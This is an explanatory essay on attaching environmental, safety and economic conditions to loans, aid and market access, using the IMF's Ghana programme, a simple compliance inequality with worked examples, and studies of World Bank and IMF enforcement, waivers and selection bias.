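# Conditioning aid, loans and market access on environmental or safety standards, and whether it works

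## What conditionality is and how its success is judged

Conditionality means making a benefit depend on the recipient meeting a stated requirement. The benefit may be a loan, a grant, membership of an organisation or permission to sell in a market. The requirement may concern a budget deficit, the closure of an unsafe reactor, the treatment of families who lose their land to a dam, or the security of a data centre that houses AI chips. Governments, development banks and trading blocs use conditionality mostly where they have no legal power to order the change they want. People disagree about whether it works, partly because they mean different things by "works".

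An ordinary building loan has most of the same parts. Suppose a bank agrees to lend a couple €200,000 to build a house. Before it pays anything, it asks for the building permit and an insurance policy. It then pays in stages, first when the foundations are in and again when the roof is on, and sends a surveyor each time. If rain delays the roof by two weeks, the bank will probably pay anyway, but it will not pay if the couple has spent the money on a car. One important difference is that the couple wants the house, whereas a government that promises to close a reactor may not want to close it.

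### The main forms

A policy loan goes into a government's budget rather than to a particular project, in return for changes in law or policy. The World Bank's adjustment loans, which began in the 1980s, are the best-known example. The government can spend the money on salaries or debt, so the lender is in effect paying for the decision to change the law or policy.

In project finance, a safeguard is a rule that a lender sets to prevent a project from harming people or the environment. The World Bank's rules on resettlement are an example. Safeguards cover only the project the lender finances, so a government can compensate families fairly when a bank-financed dam floods their fields and, in the same year, evict others for a road it funds itself.

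Membership conditions apply to countries that want to join an organization. A candidate for the European Union must adopt the acquis, the whole body of EU law. Membership is a very large reward, but it is granted only once, and existing members cannot easily take it back.

A market access condition is a standard that a product, firm or country must meet before it may enter or operate in a market. No one gives or lends money in return for compliance. The condition often applies to a company rather than a government, and the pressure to comply lasts as long as the company wants to sell in that market.

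Those who impose conditions usually justify them as good for the recipient or as protection for the lender's money. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency, says that conditions help a borrower solve its payments problem without harming its own or other countries' prosperity. It says they also make repayment more likely, so that the money can go to the next country in need. Individual donor governments often rely on the large lenders' judgement. The political scientist Montinola (2007) notes in *When Does Aid Conditionality Work?* that they have often paid only while the recipient was "on track" with an IMF or World Bank programme. One failed review can therefore stop several flows of money at once.

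Those who set and accept conditions also have motives besides the official ones. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* reports that countries aligned with the Fund's Western shareholders are more likely to get IMF loans, and on softer terms. An importing country that sets a safety standard may also be protecting its own producers. A finance minister in a recipient country may find an outside condition useful when the rest of the cabinet opposes a reform the minister wants.

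### One loan, from negotiation to last payment

Lenders use the same tools for environmental and safety conditions as the IMF used in its recent economic loan to Ghana. Ghana lost access to international bond markets in late 2021. Inflation reached 54 per cent in December 2022, and by the end of February 2023 the central bank's usable reserves covered half a month of imports, according to the IMF's loan documents, *Request for an Arrangement Under the Extended Credit Facility* (2023).

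In December 2022 the IMF (2022) announced a staff-level agreement with Ghana. IMF and Ghanaian officials had settled the policies, but the Fund's executive board still had to approve them. Approval took another five months. In the meantime, the government completed an exchange of its domestic debt and obtained financing assurances from its foreign creditors, according to the Ghana News Agency's *IMF to disburse $600m to Ghana as Board approves $3bn loan request*.

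Ghana also had to complete five prior actions, which are steps a recipient must take before the lender pays any money. The IMF also uses the term for steps it wants before a later review. One prior action was to publish an audit of emergency Covid-19 spending, which appeared in January 2023. The auditors had found that the state paid in advance for goods that never arrived, and that medical equipment went to facilities with no Covid patients. GhanaWeb's *Analysis of proposed structural conditionality under Ghana's ECF for 2023-24* describes another upfront demand, a rise of at least 29 per cent in the average electricity tariff.

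A prior action lets the lender see the result before it releases the money, but it is better suited to steps a government can finish quickly. Ghana, for example, could publish an audit by a given date. The auditors also recommended recovering the lost money, but that would take much longer, and the government committed only to following up.

The board approved about $3 billion on 17 May 2023 and released some $600 million at once. The rest was to come in instalments, with a review every six months. The IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality* define a performance criterion as a clearly specified variable or measure so important that missing it should interrupt payment. Ghana's included its foreign reserves, new central bank lending to the government and the primary balance, which is the budget balance before interest. The board also considers indicative targets, such as Ghana's floor for social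 spending, and structural benchmarks, which cover reforms that are hard to express in figures. Missing one of these does not by itself stop the money. An environmental condition such as "strengthen the inspectorate" would tend to fall into this weaker class, because an outsider cannot easily tell when a government has met it.

Before the 2024 election, spending overran, unpaid bills piled up and reforms stalled. The IMF had projected a primary surplus of 0.5 per cent of GDP for that year, but the preliminary result was a deficit of 3.3 per cent. The new government passed a tighter budget, ordered an audit of the unpaid bills and aimed for a surplus of 1.5 per cent in 2025. Because of these corrections, the IMF completed its fourth review in July 2025 and released about $367 million (IMF 2025). In December it released a further $385 million, despite delays to some of the harder structural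 reforms (IMF 2025).

Ghana's last instalment needed a waiver, which is a decision to pay although the borrower has missed a condition. At the end of 2025, the central bank's claims on the government and public entities exceeded their ceiling. Xinhua's *IMF board approves final 371-mln-USD disbursement for Ghana after economic reform review* (2026) attributes the breach to cost-sharing under a domestic gold-buying programme and describes it as small and temporary. The IMF may grant a waiver only if it is satisfied that the lending programme will still succeed, either because the miss was minor or temporary or because the government has taken corrective action. The board accepted Ghana's case on 27 July 2026 and approved the final $371 million.

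Ghana also asked for a further 36-month arrangement that carries no money. MyJoyOnline's *IMF Board completes 6th and final review of ECF programme* explains that the arrangement signals that the government will stick to its policies, which helps to attract donors and investors.

So far the lender has lent in return for promises and checked them as they fell due. The alternative is selectivity, which means giving benefits to those who already meet a standard. A strictly selective lender would have turned Ghana away in 2023 and might well lend to it today. The IMF's rules include a mild form of selectivity. It approves a request only if the government is "sufficiently committed" to the programme, and it takes past performance into account when it sets conditions. Selectivity spares the lender a good deal of bargaining and some broken promises, but people in countries with the worst standards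 lose out because their governments get nothing.

### Four questions about success

By July 2026 Ghana's inflation was down to 5.3 per cent, and its risk of debt distress had fallen to moderate two years earlier than the IMF had expected. These improvements followed the IMF's loan conditions, but also a debt restructuring, the election of a new government and historically high prices for gold, one of Ghana's main exports. The IMF itself gave part of the credit to commodity prices, according to TimesLIVE's *Ghana meets debt target and gets final R6.2bn loan from IMF* (2026). Asking whether the loan "worked" could mean asking whether Ghana met the conditions on paper, whether the state now manages its money differently, whether the economy is healthier, or whether any of this would have happened without the loan.

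Different measures of success can give very different answers, as an invented case shows. A bank agrees to lend a government $100 million on condition that it passes a wastewater law and issues discharge permits to all 40 towns along a river. Parliament passes the law and the ministry issues the 40 permits, so the government has fully complied on paper and the bank pays out the full loan.

An engineer then visits the towns unannounced and finds 24 treatment plants running. The other 16 towns have built plants but keep them switched off to save electricity. Those 16 show formal compliance, which means they meet the condition on paper without changing practice. So practice has changed in 60 per cent of the towns.

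Downstream, organic pollution has fallen by 30 per cent in five years. It would have fallen further, but farms along the river have started to spread more manure. No lender attached any condition to a similar river across the border. Pollution there fell by 20 per cent over the same period, because a food company that buys from both valleys had begun to require treatment. If pollution would have changed by the same percentage in both rivers without the loan, the loan accounts for about 10 of the 30 percentage points.

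The bank can truthfully report full compliance even though two-thirds of the improvement was coming anyway. A program can also do worse on compliance than on results. If parliament missed its deadline but the towns, expecting the law, started up their plants early, the bank would record a failure while the river was getting cleaner.

Each question also needs different evidence: the lender's files for the first, inspections for the second, measurements from before and after for the third, and a comparison with somewhere else for the fourth. Much of the older literature answers the easiest question. Montinola collects several counts of completed programmes: 14 out of 30 IMF programmes between 1974 and 1984, 56 per cent of those between 1992 and 1998, and about two-thirds of World Bank adjustment programmes between 1980 and 1995. These figures don't show whether a completed programme needed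 waivers, as Ghana's did, or whether an abandoned one changed something before it collapsed.

A lender could try to close the gap by paying for results directly. The IMF allows conditions on actions (pass the law) and on outcomes (reach the target), but only if they are reasonably within the borrower's direct or indirect control. A clean-water target for the river may not meet that test. In a drought there is less water to dilute the sewage, so a town that runs its plant faithfully could still miss the target. Paying only for laws avoids that unfairness, but the lender may get laws without cleaner water.

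### Why a simple comparison misleads

Nobody can observe the same country with and without a loan, so the obvious substitute is to compare countries that took conditional money with those that did not. But lenders choose whom to fund, and governments that already want a reform accept conditions on it more readily. This selection problem can make conditions appear to have a large effect when they have none.

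Suppose that 40 out of 100 governments already plan to pass a wastewater law and the other 60 do not. A bank offers each of them a loan on condition that it passes one, and 36 of the 40 accept, along with 12 of the 60. Suppose also that the loan changes no government's decision, so all of the 40 pass the law and none of the 60 do. The law is then in place in 36 of the 48 borrowers (75 per cent) and 4 of the 52 others (about 8 per cent). The loan caused none of this difference of 67 percentage points, which arises because governments that already planned to pass the law were more likely to borrow.

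A rule like the IMF's, under which only committed governments qualify, creates this pattern in the data. The rule is sensible for a lender, but it makes the effects of the lending harder to measure later.

Bias can also make conditions look less effective than they are. Countries go to the IMF when they are in trouble, and one with 54 per cent inflation will look worse than most non-borrowers for some time, whatever its loan conditions achieve. Favouritism also distorts comparisons. If friendly governments get softer terms, they will find those terms easier to meet, so compliance may look best among the governments that were asked to do the least.

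An average effect near zero can also hide success in some countries behind failure in others. In data on 67 countries from 1980 to 1999, Montinola found that aid was associated with improving budget balances only in the more democratic ones. The proposed reason is that elected leaders have to spend aid as it arrives, while autocrats can stockpile it, so a delayed payment hurts elected leaders more. That is plausible, but the data include all official development assistance, whatever its conditions, and a similar pattern could arise if donors favoured democracies that were about to cut their deficits anyway.

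Random assignment would remove the problem, but lenders do not assign large loans at random, so researchers use designs that reduce it. One is a matched comparison, which pairs each borrower with a non-borrower that had, for example, similar income or pollution levels before the loan. Matching removes only measured differences. In the example of the 100 governments, pairing by income would achieve little because the governments differ in their intentions. It would be better to pair countries that already had a draft wastewater bill before parliament.

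A second design uses the timing of adoption. If towns began building treatment plants two years before anyone mentioned a loan, the loan did not prompt them to start. Where countries sign up in different years, researchers can use those that sign late as a comparison group for those that sign early. They have to choose the starting date carefully. Ghana published its Covid audit four months before the board approved the loan, so a study that used the approval date as its starting point would wrongly count the audit as unprompted.

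Satellite data help in another way, by supplying measurements that the borrower's ministries did not produce. Images of forest cover or of algae in a lake exist for places with and without a loan, often from years before the lender arrived, so the other two designs can use them. They do not remove selection by themselves, since a government that wanted to save its forest would look successful in the images with or without the bank. Satellites also cannot measure compliance with many standards, such as whether a displaced family received a fair price for its land or whether a reactor's operators follow their procedures.

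## Working out whether a reward can change a government's decision

A government can sometimes ignore a condition and still receive the money. Ghana, for example, received its last IMF instalment although it had breached a ceiling. Anyone who designs a condition therefore has to estimate how much better off the government would be if it complied than if it ignored the condition, and that depends on more than the size of the reward.

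A useful way to make the estimate is the external incentives model, in which governments adopt rules to get a reward, after weighing it against the drawbacks at home. In *Governance by Conditionality*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) used case studies from many policy areas to examine how candidate countries took over EU rules during the EU's eastward enlargement. They found that this model explained the pattern best.

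*The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017) restates the model. A government is more likely to comply if the reward is large, tangible and close in time, and if it knows exactly what it has to do. The offer must also be credible, meaning the government believes it will get the reward if it complies and won't if it doesn't. The government weighs the reward against the adoption cost, which is the money and political power that it and its supporters would lose by complying. Part of that cost may come from veto players, which are people or bodies that can block the change, such as a coalition partner or a powerful union. A ministry may also be willing to comply but lack the staff or money.

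### The comparison in numbers

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier describe the decision in words, but its core fits into one inequality. A government complies if

(p − q) × R > C

R is what the reward is worth to the government, and C is the adoption cost. The chance of getting the reward is p if the government complies and q if it doesn't. A credible promise brings p close to 1, and a credible threat brings q close to 0.

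Suppose a lender offers a government $100 million to close an old lead smelter. Closing it would cost the government the equivalent of $30 million in lost taxes, payments to workers and lost votes. If the government closes the smelter, it has a 95 per cent chance of getting the money, so closing it is worth $95 million − $30 million = $65 million on average. The table compares this with leaving the smelter open.

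| Reward | Chance of payment without compliance | Value of complying | Value of ignoring the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 65 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 65 | 30 |
| 150 | 0.8 | 112.5 | 120 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 160 |

This government does better by keeping the smelter open if the lender pays 80 per cent of governments that ignore its conditions, but closing it is clearly better if the lender pays only 30 per cent of them. Raising the reward does little while the lender still pays most non-compliers, because a bigger reward also makes ignoring the condition more attractive. With q at 0.8, even doubling the reward only makes the two options equally good. Cutting q to 0.65 would achieve as much with the original $100 million and save the lender money.

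The government's third option is formal compliance. It could publish a closure order and run the furnaces at night, at a cost of only 5. If nobody finds out, it has the same 95 per cent chance of payment. If the lender finds out, the government forfeits the reward. Real closure costs 25 more than the pretence, so it is the better choice only if the expected loss from detection is greater than 25. Since the reward is worth 95, the chance of detection has to exceed 25 divided by 95, or about 26 per cent.

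That figure assumes that the lender refuses to pay any government it catches. If it still pays 30 per cent of them, the chance of detection has to exceed about 38 per cent. If it pays 80 per cent, no amount of inspection is enough, because a government that is certain to be caught can still expect 80 − 5 = 75, against 65 for really closing the smelter. A lender in that position should make sure it will refuse payment before it hires more inspectors.

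### What else changes the result

A vague condition weakens the incentive to comply. The government can't be sure its efforts will count, so p falls, and the lender finds it harder to show that the government has failed, so q rises. If "close the smelter by June" becomes "reduce the smelter's impact", p might drop from 0.95 to 0.75 and q might rise from 0.3 to 0.5. The gain from complying is then 25, which no longer covers the cost of 30. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier observe that vagueness leads governments to delay, do too little or take the wrong measures.

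Delay matters because the government usually pays the adoption cost first. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $100 million in ten years' time is worth about $39 million today. Even with q at 0.3, the gain from complying shrinks to $25 million, so the government would keep the smelter open. A minister facing an election in two years may discount the future much more steeply. Distant rewards are also easier to doubt, which lowers p.

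Even if a lender's threat to withhold a reward is perfectly credible, it can fail to change a government's decision because the government doubts it will be paid for complying. If the government sees only a 25% chance of being paid, a reward of 100 is worth at most 25 to it. Greece, for example, blocked the start of Macedonia's EU accession talks for years over the country's name, although the European Commission had recommended opening them. A strong bargaining position makes this problem worse. A bloc that gains little from admitting a small country can credibly threaten to refuse it, but the country may then doubt that it will ever get in. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier expect that as the EU spends more on preparing a candidate, its promise of membership becomes more believable and its threat to withhold membership less so.

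Aid from other donors can also make the reward too small to change the decision. Suppose another government will provide $60 million, with no conditions, if the first lender refuses to pay. Only the remaining $40 million of the reward is then at stake, and 0.65 × 40 = 26, which is again less than the cost. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) list four main limits on conditionality: competition among donors, evasion by recipients, weak threats and the cost of monitoring.

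A country can also gain overall from complying while someone who can block compliance loses. In the version where the lender pays only 30 per cent of non-compliers, the country gains 65 from complying, at a cost of 30. But suppose the governor of the smelter's province can block the closure, and the province would bear 20 of the cost and receive 5 of the reward. The governor will block the closure unless the province's share of the reward rises to about 31, since 0.65 × 31 is just over 20. The lender could write that share into the agreement without changing the total reward.

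### Why lenders pay governments that have not complied

The most sympathetic reason donors keep paying is that withholding money hurts people who did nothing wrong. Before a programme starts, a donor that cares about poverty wants to threaten to stop paying if the government does not reform. If the government then fails to reform, its citizens still need the money as much as before, so the donor pays. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. In Jakob Svensson's model, set out in *When is foreign aid policy credible*, a government that expects aid to follow need has little incentive to reduce that need. According to Berlinschi's (2014) summary of the literature, more altruistic donors find it harder to cut off governments that do not reform.

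The dilemma is especially awkward when the money pays for safety. If a lender stops financing a smelter's filters because the government broke a promise, people living nearby keep breathing the fumes.

Aid agencies also have their own reasons to keep paying. In *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (2006), Svensson cites research at Sida, the Swedish aid agency. Only 2 per cent of the staff interviewed said promotion depended on how well their past projects performed. In many country departments, as much as 40 per cent of the year's spending took place in the last two months of the budget cycle. An agency that leaves money unspent may get a smaller budget the next year.

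The usual order of decisions adds to the pressure. A parliament or board first commits money to a country or project, and officials decide later whether to release it. By then they typically have no other use for the money, so the agency gains nothing by refusing to pay. In the 200 structural adjustment programmes Svensson studied, the share of committed money that lenders paid out during the reform period was not correlated with whether the government carried out the agreed reforms. In the inequality, p and q were about equal, so a larger loan would have made no difference. But the data cover only payments within each programme, so they would not show whether a government lost its next loan.

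Companies that supply aid projects also want the aid to be paid, and unlike the recipient's citizens, they can lobby the donor's politicians. Villanger (2003), in *Company influence on foreign aid disbursment*, asks whether a threat to withhold aid can be credible when companies press the donor to pay despite unmet conditions.

Another explanation is defensive lending, or making new loans so that a borrower can keep up payments on old ones. Birdsall, Claessens and Diwan (2002), in *Policy Selectivity Forgone*, studied 37 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1978 and 1998. They measured each country's grants and new loans minus its repayments. Where debt was low, countries with better policies received more. Among countries with high debts, owed largely to institutions such as the World Bank and the IMF, those with below-average policies received about 2 percentage points of GDP more than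 the others. Birdsall and colleagues argue that donors feared arrears because a country that stopped repaying these institutions would have lost access to new lending from them and then from other donors, and the failure of past aid would have become visible.

Geginat and Kraay (2012), in *Does IDA Engage in Defensive Lending?*, are sceptical that the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's arm for low-income countries, lends defensively. Both worked at the Bank. IDA divides its money by a formula based on income, policy quality and population, so they could check whether heavy debtors received more than the formula implied. New lending was correlated with repayments, but the correlation largely vanished once they removed a handful of countries that had stopped repaying, where lending and repayments had collapsed together. They also found no extra lending to IDA's largest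 debtors or to countries with weak policies.

The two results are compatible. Birdsall and colleagues found the pattern especially among individual donor governments, whose money may have helped borrowers repay the World Bank and others. A worried lender can also soften its terms without changing how much it lends. Geginat and Kraay cite evidence that the IMF attaches less rigorous conditions where it already has a lot of money at stake.

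IDA does carry out one threat, which is to cut off funds to countries that fall behind on repayments. Under World Bank rules, a country that is 30 days late gets no new loans, and at 60 days the Bank suspends disbursements on existing ones. These rules leave officials little room to act on sympathy or pressure to spend. A lender could enforce a safety condition just as automatically, as long as a breach is as easy to establish as a missed repayment.

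Svensson's remedy, in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work* (2003), is to make recipients compete. Instead of promising $100 million to each of four governments that have agreed to close a smelter, the lender would set aside $400 million for the group and divide it according to performance. If one government keeps its smelter open, the others get its share, so the money withheld still does some good. If all four fall behind after a crash in metal prices, the lender can also infer that they had a common problem. But the recipients might collude, and aid managers might resist losing discretion. The scheme also needs several comparable recipients, so it would not help a lender worried about one dangerous reactor.

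### Ownership, persuasion and technical help

Many development economists, including Tony Killick and Paul Collier, drew a different lesson from the disappointing loans of the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that governments reform when they and their supporters want to, and that outside money seldom changes their minds. In aid jargon, reform needs domestic "ownership". Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, sums up the argument as saying that conditions don't work on unwilling governments and are unsuitable for willing ones. This argument leads naturally to a policy of selectivity.

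The disappointing loans are weaker evidence for ownership than they look. If lenders paid governments whether or not they reformed, as Svensson's 200 programmes suggest, then the incentives model also predicts that only willing governments would reform. When p equals q, the left side of the inequality is zero, so a government complies only if compliance leaves it no worse off. The loans' poor results may mean that rewards cannot change governments' decisions, or that lenders hardly ever made the reward depend on the reform.

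A government's willingness to reform can also depend on the offer. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier originally assumed that governments always lose something by meeting a condition, since otherwise they would already have acted. They later accepted that a government may want a reform and use the outside condition to overcome resistance at home. A prime minister who would like to close the smelter but fears the union may still need the money to win the argument.

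Another view is that governments comply because outsiders convince or teach them. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier distinguish social learning, in which officials adopt a rule because they come to see it as legitimate, from lesson-drawing, in which a government copies a foreign rule because it solves a problem at home. In the EU's eastward enlargement, both mattered mostly where membership did not depend on the rule.

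Morrissey gives persuasion more weight. Conditionality "evidently failed" if the test is whether governments carried out specified policies before the loan ended. Over five to ten years, however, African governments opened up their trade considerably, broadly in the direction donors had recommended. Morrissey credits a long relationship in which donors supplied information and technical assistance and kept talking to governments. But the same donors attached conditions to their loans throughout, so the effect of the advice is hard to separate from that of the money. Some of these countries might also have opened up without either.

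Technical help lowers C in the inequality. Suppose 20 of the smelter's 30 in costs goes on cleaning up the site and retraining workers, and the lender pays for this directly as the work is done. The remaining cost is 10. Even a lender that pays 80 per cent of non-compliers now offers enough, since 0.15 × 100 = 15, which is more than 10. Such help can work where nobody believes the threat, but only if it reduces the cost of closure. If the government can spend the retraining money on something else, that money adds to the reward instead of lowering C.

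### Evidence that would separate the accounts

A good first step is to check when the government acted. If incentives drive compliance, work on closing smelters should speed up when a credible offer arrives and as payment dates approach. It should slow down after the lender pays a neighbouring country that ignored the same condition. If domestic ownership of the policy matters most, closures should follow elections or local protests, including in countries that received no offer. If persuasion matters most, closures should follow contact with foreign engineers and regulators, even when governments are offered little money.

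Researchers learn more from cases where the reward and the rule's appeal vary separately. A government might face strong pressure to adopt a rule its officials consider illegitimate, and weak pressure to adopt one they already accept. Schwellnus (2005), in *The Adoption of Nondiscrimination and Minority Protection Rules*, compared Romania, Hungary and Poland on rules that differed in both respects. The incentives model gave a good first explanation of which rules they adopted, though three countries are a small sample.

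A government's behaviour after it receives the reward is also informative, because p − q then falls to zero unless a new penalty replaces the old threat. The EU's eastern members went on applying most single-market rules after they joined, which Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier call puzzling for their own model. Officials may have come to believe in the rules, but the EU can also take members to court and fine them, so continued compliance is not clear evidence of persuasion.

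One weakness of the incentives model is that a researcher can always explain a failure afterwards by saying that the threat was not credible. The 2019 journal version of *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* acknowledges that the model's conditions are highly abstract and need to be made specific before anyone can test them properly. A fair test therefore requires estimates of p, q and C made before the outcome is known. The lender's files are the obvious source for q. If 16 of the last 20 governments that missed a similar condition were paid within a year, 0.8 is a reasonable first estimate of q. But if most of those 16 missed narrowly, as Ghana did, that estimate will be too high for a government that plans to do nothing.

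## Writing policy conditions and deciding when to withhold the loan

Policy loans are the largest test so far of whether outsiders can change a government's policies by attaching conditions to money. The World Bank began making them in 1980, and the IMF approved 668 programmes with conditions between that year and 2009. Most of these conditions concerned budgets, banks and state companies rather than environmental or safety standards, but the lenders still had to decide how much change to require, how to check whether governments had made it, and whether to withhold money if they had not.

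### How a loan collects its conditions

An IMF programme starts with the area department, the staff who deal with the country. They draft a plan and send it to departments that specialise in subjects such as taxation or monetary policy, which can add their own conditions. Senior management clears the plan, and a mission then negotiates with the government. The government sets out its promises in a letter of intent, which goes back to the same departments and to management before the executive board votes. Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and Stubbs (2018), in *Unimplementable by design?*, argue that this procedure produces more conditions than a government can meet, because each department wants its own reform in the loan and none bears the consequences of an overloaded programme.

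World Bank adjustment loans of the 1980s and 1990s had a similar structure. Borrowers had to meet some conditions before approval and others before each later instalment. The average loan was a little under $160 million and had about 45 conditions.

In its early years, the IMF mostly set targets, such as for credit or foreign reserves, and let the government choose how to reach them. According to Axel Dreher's (2006) review for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, the Fund later began to prescribe the means as well, especially after 1974. It also added more structural conditions, which require changes to laws and institutions, such as the sale of a state company. The average programme had about three of these in 1987 and nine in 1999.

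### What the completion figures count

The three completion rates that Montinola collected measure different things. The lowest, 14 out of 30, covers loans from 1974 to 1984 under the Extended Fund Facility, which the IMF uses for longer programmes. The other 16 programmes were cancelled. According to Dreher's review for the IMF, borrowers carried out only six of the remaining 14 as first agreed.

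The 56 per cent figure for 1992 to 1998 comes from *What Determines the Success or Failure of Fund-Supported Programs?* (Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues, 2001) and counts programmes completed with or without waivers. Other counts are similar. In one set of 347 programmes from 1979 to 1997, the IMF and its borrowers suspended 138 before they expired, leaving 60 per cent that were not suspended.

The two-thirds figure for the World Bank is the share of loans judged successful, not a completion rate. It comes from *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000). The Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the board and not to management, judged afterwards that 117 of 182 loans, or 64 per cent, had achieved their aims. The Bank paid out almost all of the loans in full, whatever the borrower did.

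The longest series covers the 668 IMF programmes. Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis (2021), in the published version of *Unimplementable by design?*, count a programme as interrupted if the IMF never completes a review, or completes it more than 90 days late (180 days for the longer types of loan). By that standard, 371 programmes (56 per cent) were interrupted at some point, and 241 (36 per cent) never resumed. A review can also be late for reasons other than a failure to meet the loan's conditions, such as a change of government.

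Compliance looks much better when lenders count the conditions met than when they judge each country's overall record. The World Bank once reported that African governments had fully met 73 per cent of the conditions in their adjustment loans between 1980 and 1990. In 1997 it rated whole countries instead, and 14 of the 35 it assessed had a very poor record. Both results can be true, as Mosley, Noorbakhsh and Paloni explain in *The importance of a better design of conditionality for improving implementation*, because a government can meet the easy conditions and neglect the important ones. It can also carry out a reform and cancel its effect with another measure, or reverse the reform once the money has arrived.

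### Whether the lender's effort makes a difference

Dollar and Svensson's study did more than any other to turn economists towards selectivity. They began with 272 World Bank adjustment loans that ended between 1980 and 1995, and found nearly complete data for 182. For each loan, they used the evaluators' verdict on whether reform had happened, for instance whether trade had become freer. These verdicts are subjective but not arbitrary, since three years after the programmes ended, inflation had improved by about 33 percentage points more in those judged successes than in those judged failures.

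| | Rated a success (117 loans) | Rated a failure (65 loans) |
|---|---|---|
| Government came to power by election | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the programme | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Staff weeks spent on preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks spent on supervision | 69 | 101 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size ($ million) | 160 | 153 |

Countries where loans failed were less likely to have elected governments and more likely to have political crises than countries where loans succeeded, but the loans themselves were similar. Dollar and Svensson estimated the chance of success based on whether the government was elected, how stable it was, how long it had held power and how ethnically divided the country was. They put the chance at 95 per cent for a recently elected government and about 65 per cent for an unelected leader who had ruled for 13 years. These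 four factors correctly predicted the outcome of 75 per cent of the loans, compared with about 64 per cent for simply predicting that every loan would succeed.

Failed loans received almost 50% more supervision than successful ones, probably because staff rush to help loans already in trouble rather than because supervision does harm. Dollar and Svensson therefore looked for factors that change how much staff time a loan gets but should not themselves affect reform. The Bank, for example, spent more time preparing loans in Africa than similar ones in Latin America, and more on small countries than on large ones. When they used only these differences in staff time, neither preparation nor supervision had a detectable effect. They concluded that the role of donors is to "identify reformers not to create them".

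The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the slogan implies. The corrected estimate for preparation is so imprecise that the data are consistent with an effect twice as large as the uncorrected one. The study also could not test the effect of withholding money, because the Bank hardly ever withheld any. In the 1980s it approved four adjustment loans to Zambia worth $212 million and cancelled less than 2 per cent of the money, although its own evaluators rated three of the four loans as failures. As with the smelter, inspection achieves little without a credible threat. Dollar and Svensson themselves point out that the study does not show whether the offer of money made reform more likely, because every government in the sample had a loan.

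Mosley and colleagues used the Bank's ratings of 35 African countries to challenge Dollar and Svensson's study. They objected first to its measure of success. An appendix to the study says that evaluators considered both compliance and whether the reforms were well designed to reduce poverty and encourage growth, so a government could do everything it had promised and still count as a failure. The African ratings cover only compliance. They show that countries complied more often if they received more adjustment lending relative to the size of their economies, if growth and export prices held up during the programme, and if they started with smaller budget deficits. Poor countries complied less. The lender controls the amount of lending and can allow for several of the other factors, so Mosley and colleagues blamed poor compliance partly on the design of the programmes.

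Their evidence is limited, because thirty-five countries are very few for an analysis with seven explanatory factors. Growth may also be a result of compliance rather than a cause, although they tried to correct for this. They also lacked good yearly data on politics, so they used the change in investment as a stand-in, reasoning that firms invest when they trust a government to last. The results therefore do not rule out a large role for domestic politics, but they suggest that a lender should put enough money behind a reform and expect trouble when export prices fall.

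Studies of the IMF disagree in much the same way. *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues, 2003) concludes that implementation depends mainly on the borrower's domestic politics. In the longer series of 668 programmes, Reinsberg and colleagues found no significant link between a country's political institutions and the permanent breakdown of its programme, but low foreign reserves did predict breakdown. Dreher tested the same set of factors against three measures of compliance and found no clear pattern that held across all three. A lender would be unwise to refuse a country a loan because of its political profile alone.

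Montinola found that aid was associated with better budgets only in more democratic countries, even after controlling for a country's importance to powerful donors. This may be because elected governments are keener to reform, which would fit Dollar and Svensson. In that case, a lender should look for keen governments and stop bargaining. Montinola's explanation is that a delayed payment hurts elected governments more. If that is right, conditions do change decisions, at least in democracies, and threatening to delay payment is worthwhile there. A closer test would compare elected governments that had reason to expect enforcement with those that did not.

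### Enforcement and political friends

A lender's shareholders sometimes want it to overlook a breach. Kilby (2008), in *The Political Economy of Conditionality*, examined World Bank payments to 97 countries with structural adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005. Kilby used economic indicators as a rough measure of compliance, and United Nations votes to measure how closely a country sided with the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder. The Bank enforced its conditions more vigorously in countries not aligned with the United States.

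Economic indicators are a crude measure of compliance, because a government can keep its promises and its economy can still do badly. But bad luck would explain the pattern only if it hit countries friendly to the United States more often, or if the Bank was more willing to excuse it in those countries.

The evidence on the IMF is more mixed. Dreher's review for the IMF cites findings that borrowers receiving more American aid were less likely to have their programmes suspended, and that close allies of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, got fewer conditions. In the 2018 draft by Reinsberg and colleagues, countries that voted with the G7 had more conditions, but the IMF waived a larger share of them. These are simple averages that don't adjust for other differences between the countries. The published article found no link between voting with the United States and permanent breakdown.

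Favouritism makes the threat to withhold a loan weaker for some recipients than for others. An ally may reasonably expect to be paid even after a breach, and giving every recipient the same warning will not change that expectation. Shareholders have less to lobby about under an automatic rule, like the World Bank's on late repayments, than under a clause that has the board consider "overall progress".

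### Few conditions or many

A long list of conditions makes at least one breach very likely. Suppose a government has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each condition, and the chances are independent. Its chance of meeting all of them is 77 per cent with five conditions, 36 per cent with 20, and 10 per cent with 45. A lender with 45 conditions must either withhold the loan from nearly all borrowers or overlook their breaches, and borrowers can predict which it will do.

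The IMF's records fit this account. Reinsberg and colleagues found that, in programmes from 1980 to 2009, the IMF waived a larger share of conditions where there were more of them. The effect was modest, as 42 extra conditions went with a rise of about 2.4 percentage points. The kind of condition made a bigger difference. For most of the period, the IMF waived fewer than 5 per cent of its conditions on quantities such as credit and reserves, but the share of structural conditions it waived rose from about 5 per cent in the mid-1980s to about 30 per cent in the mid-2000s.

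Difficult countries might get both more conditions and more waivers, in which case the long list would not be causing the waivers. But the link remained after the study controlled for many economic and political differences. It is less clear whether long lists cause programmes to break down permanently. The draft found no robust link between the number of conditions and permanent breakdown, which it argued was a poor measure of compliance. The 2021 article used permanent breakdown as its main measure and did find a link. The results may differ because the article counted only the conditions set in a programme's first year. Programmes that collapse early have less time to be given more conditions, so counting conditions over a programme's whole life could hide the effect.

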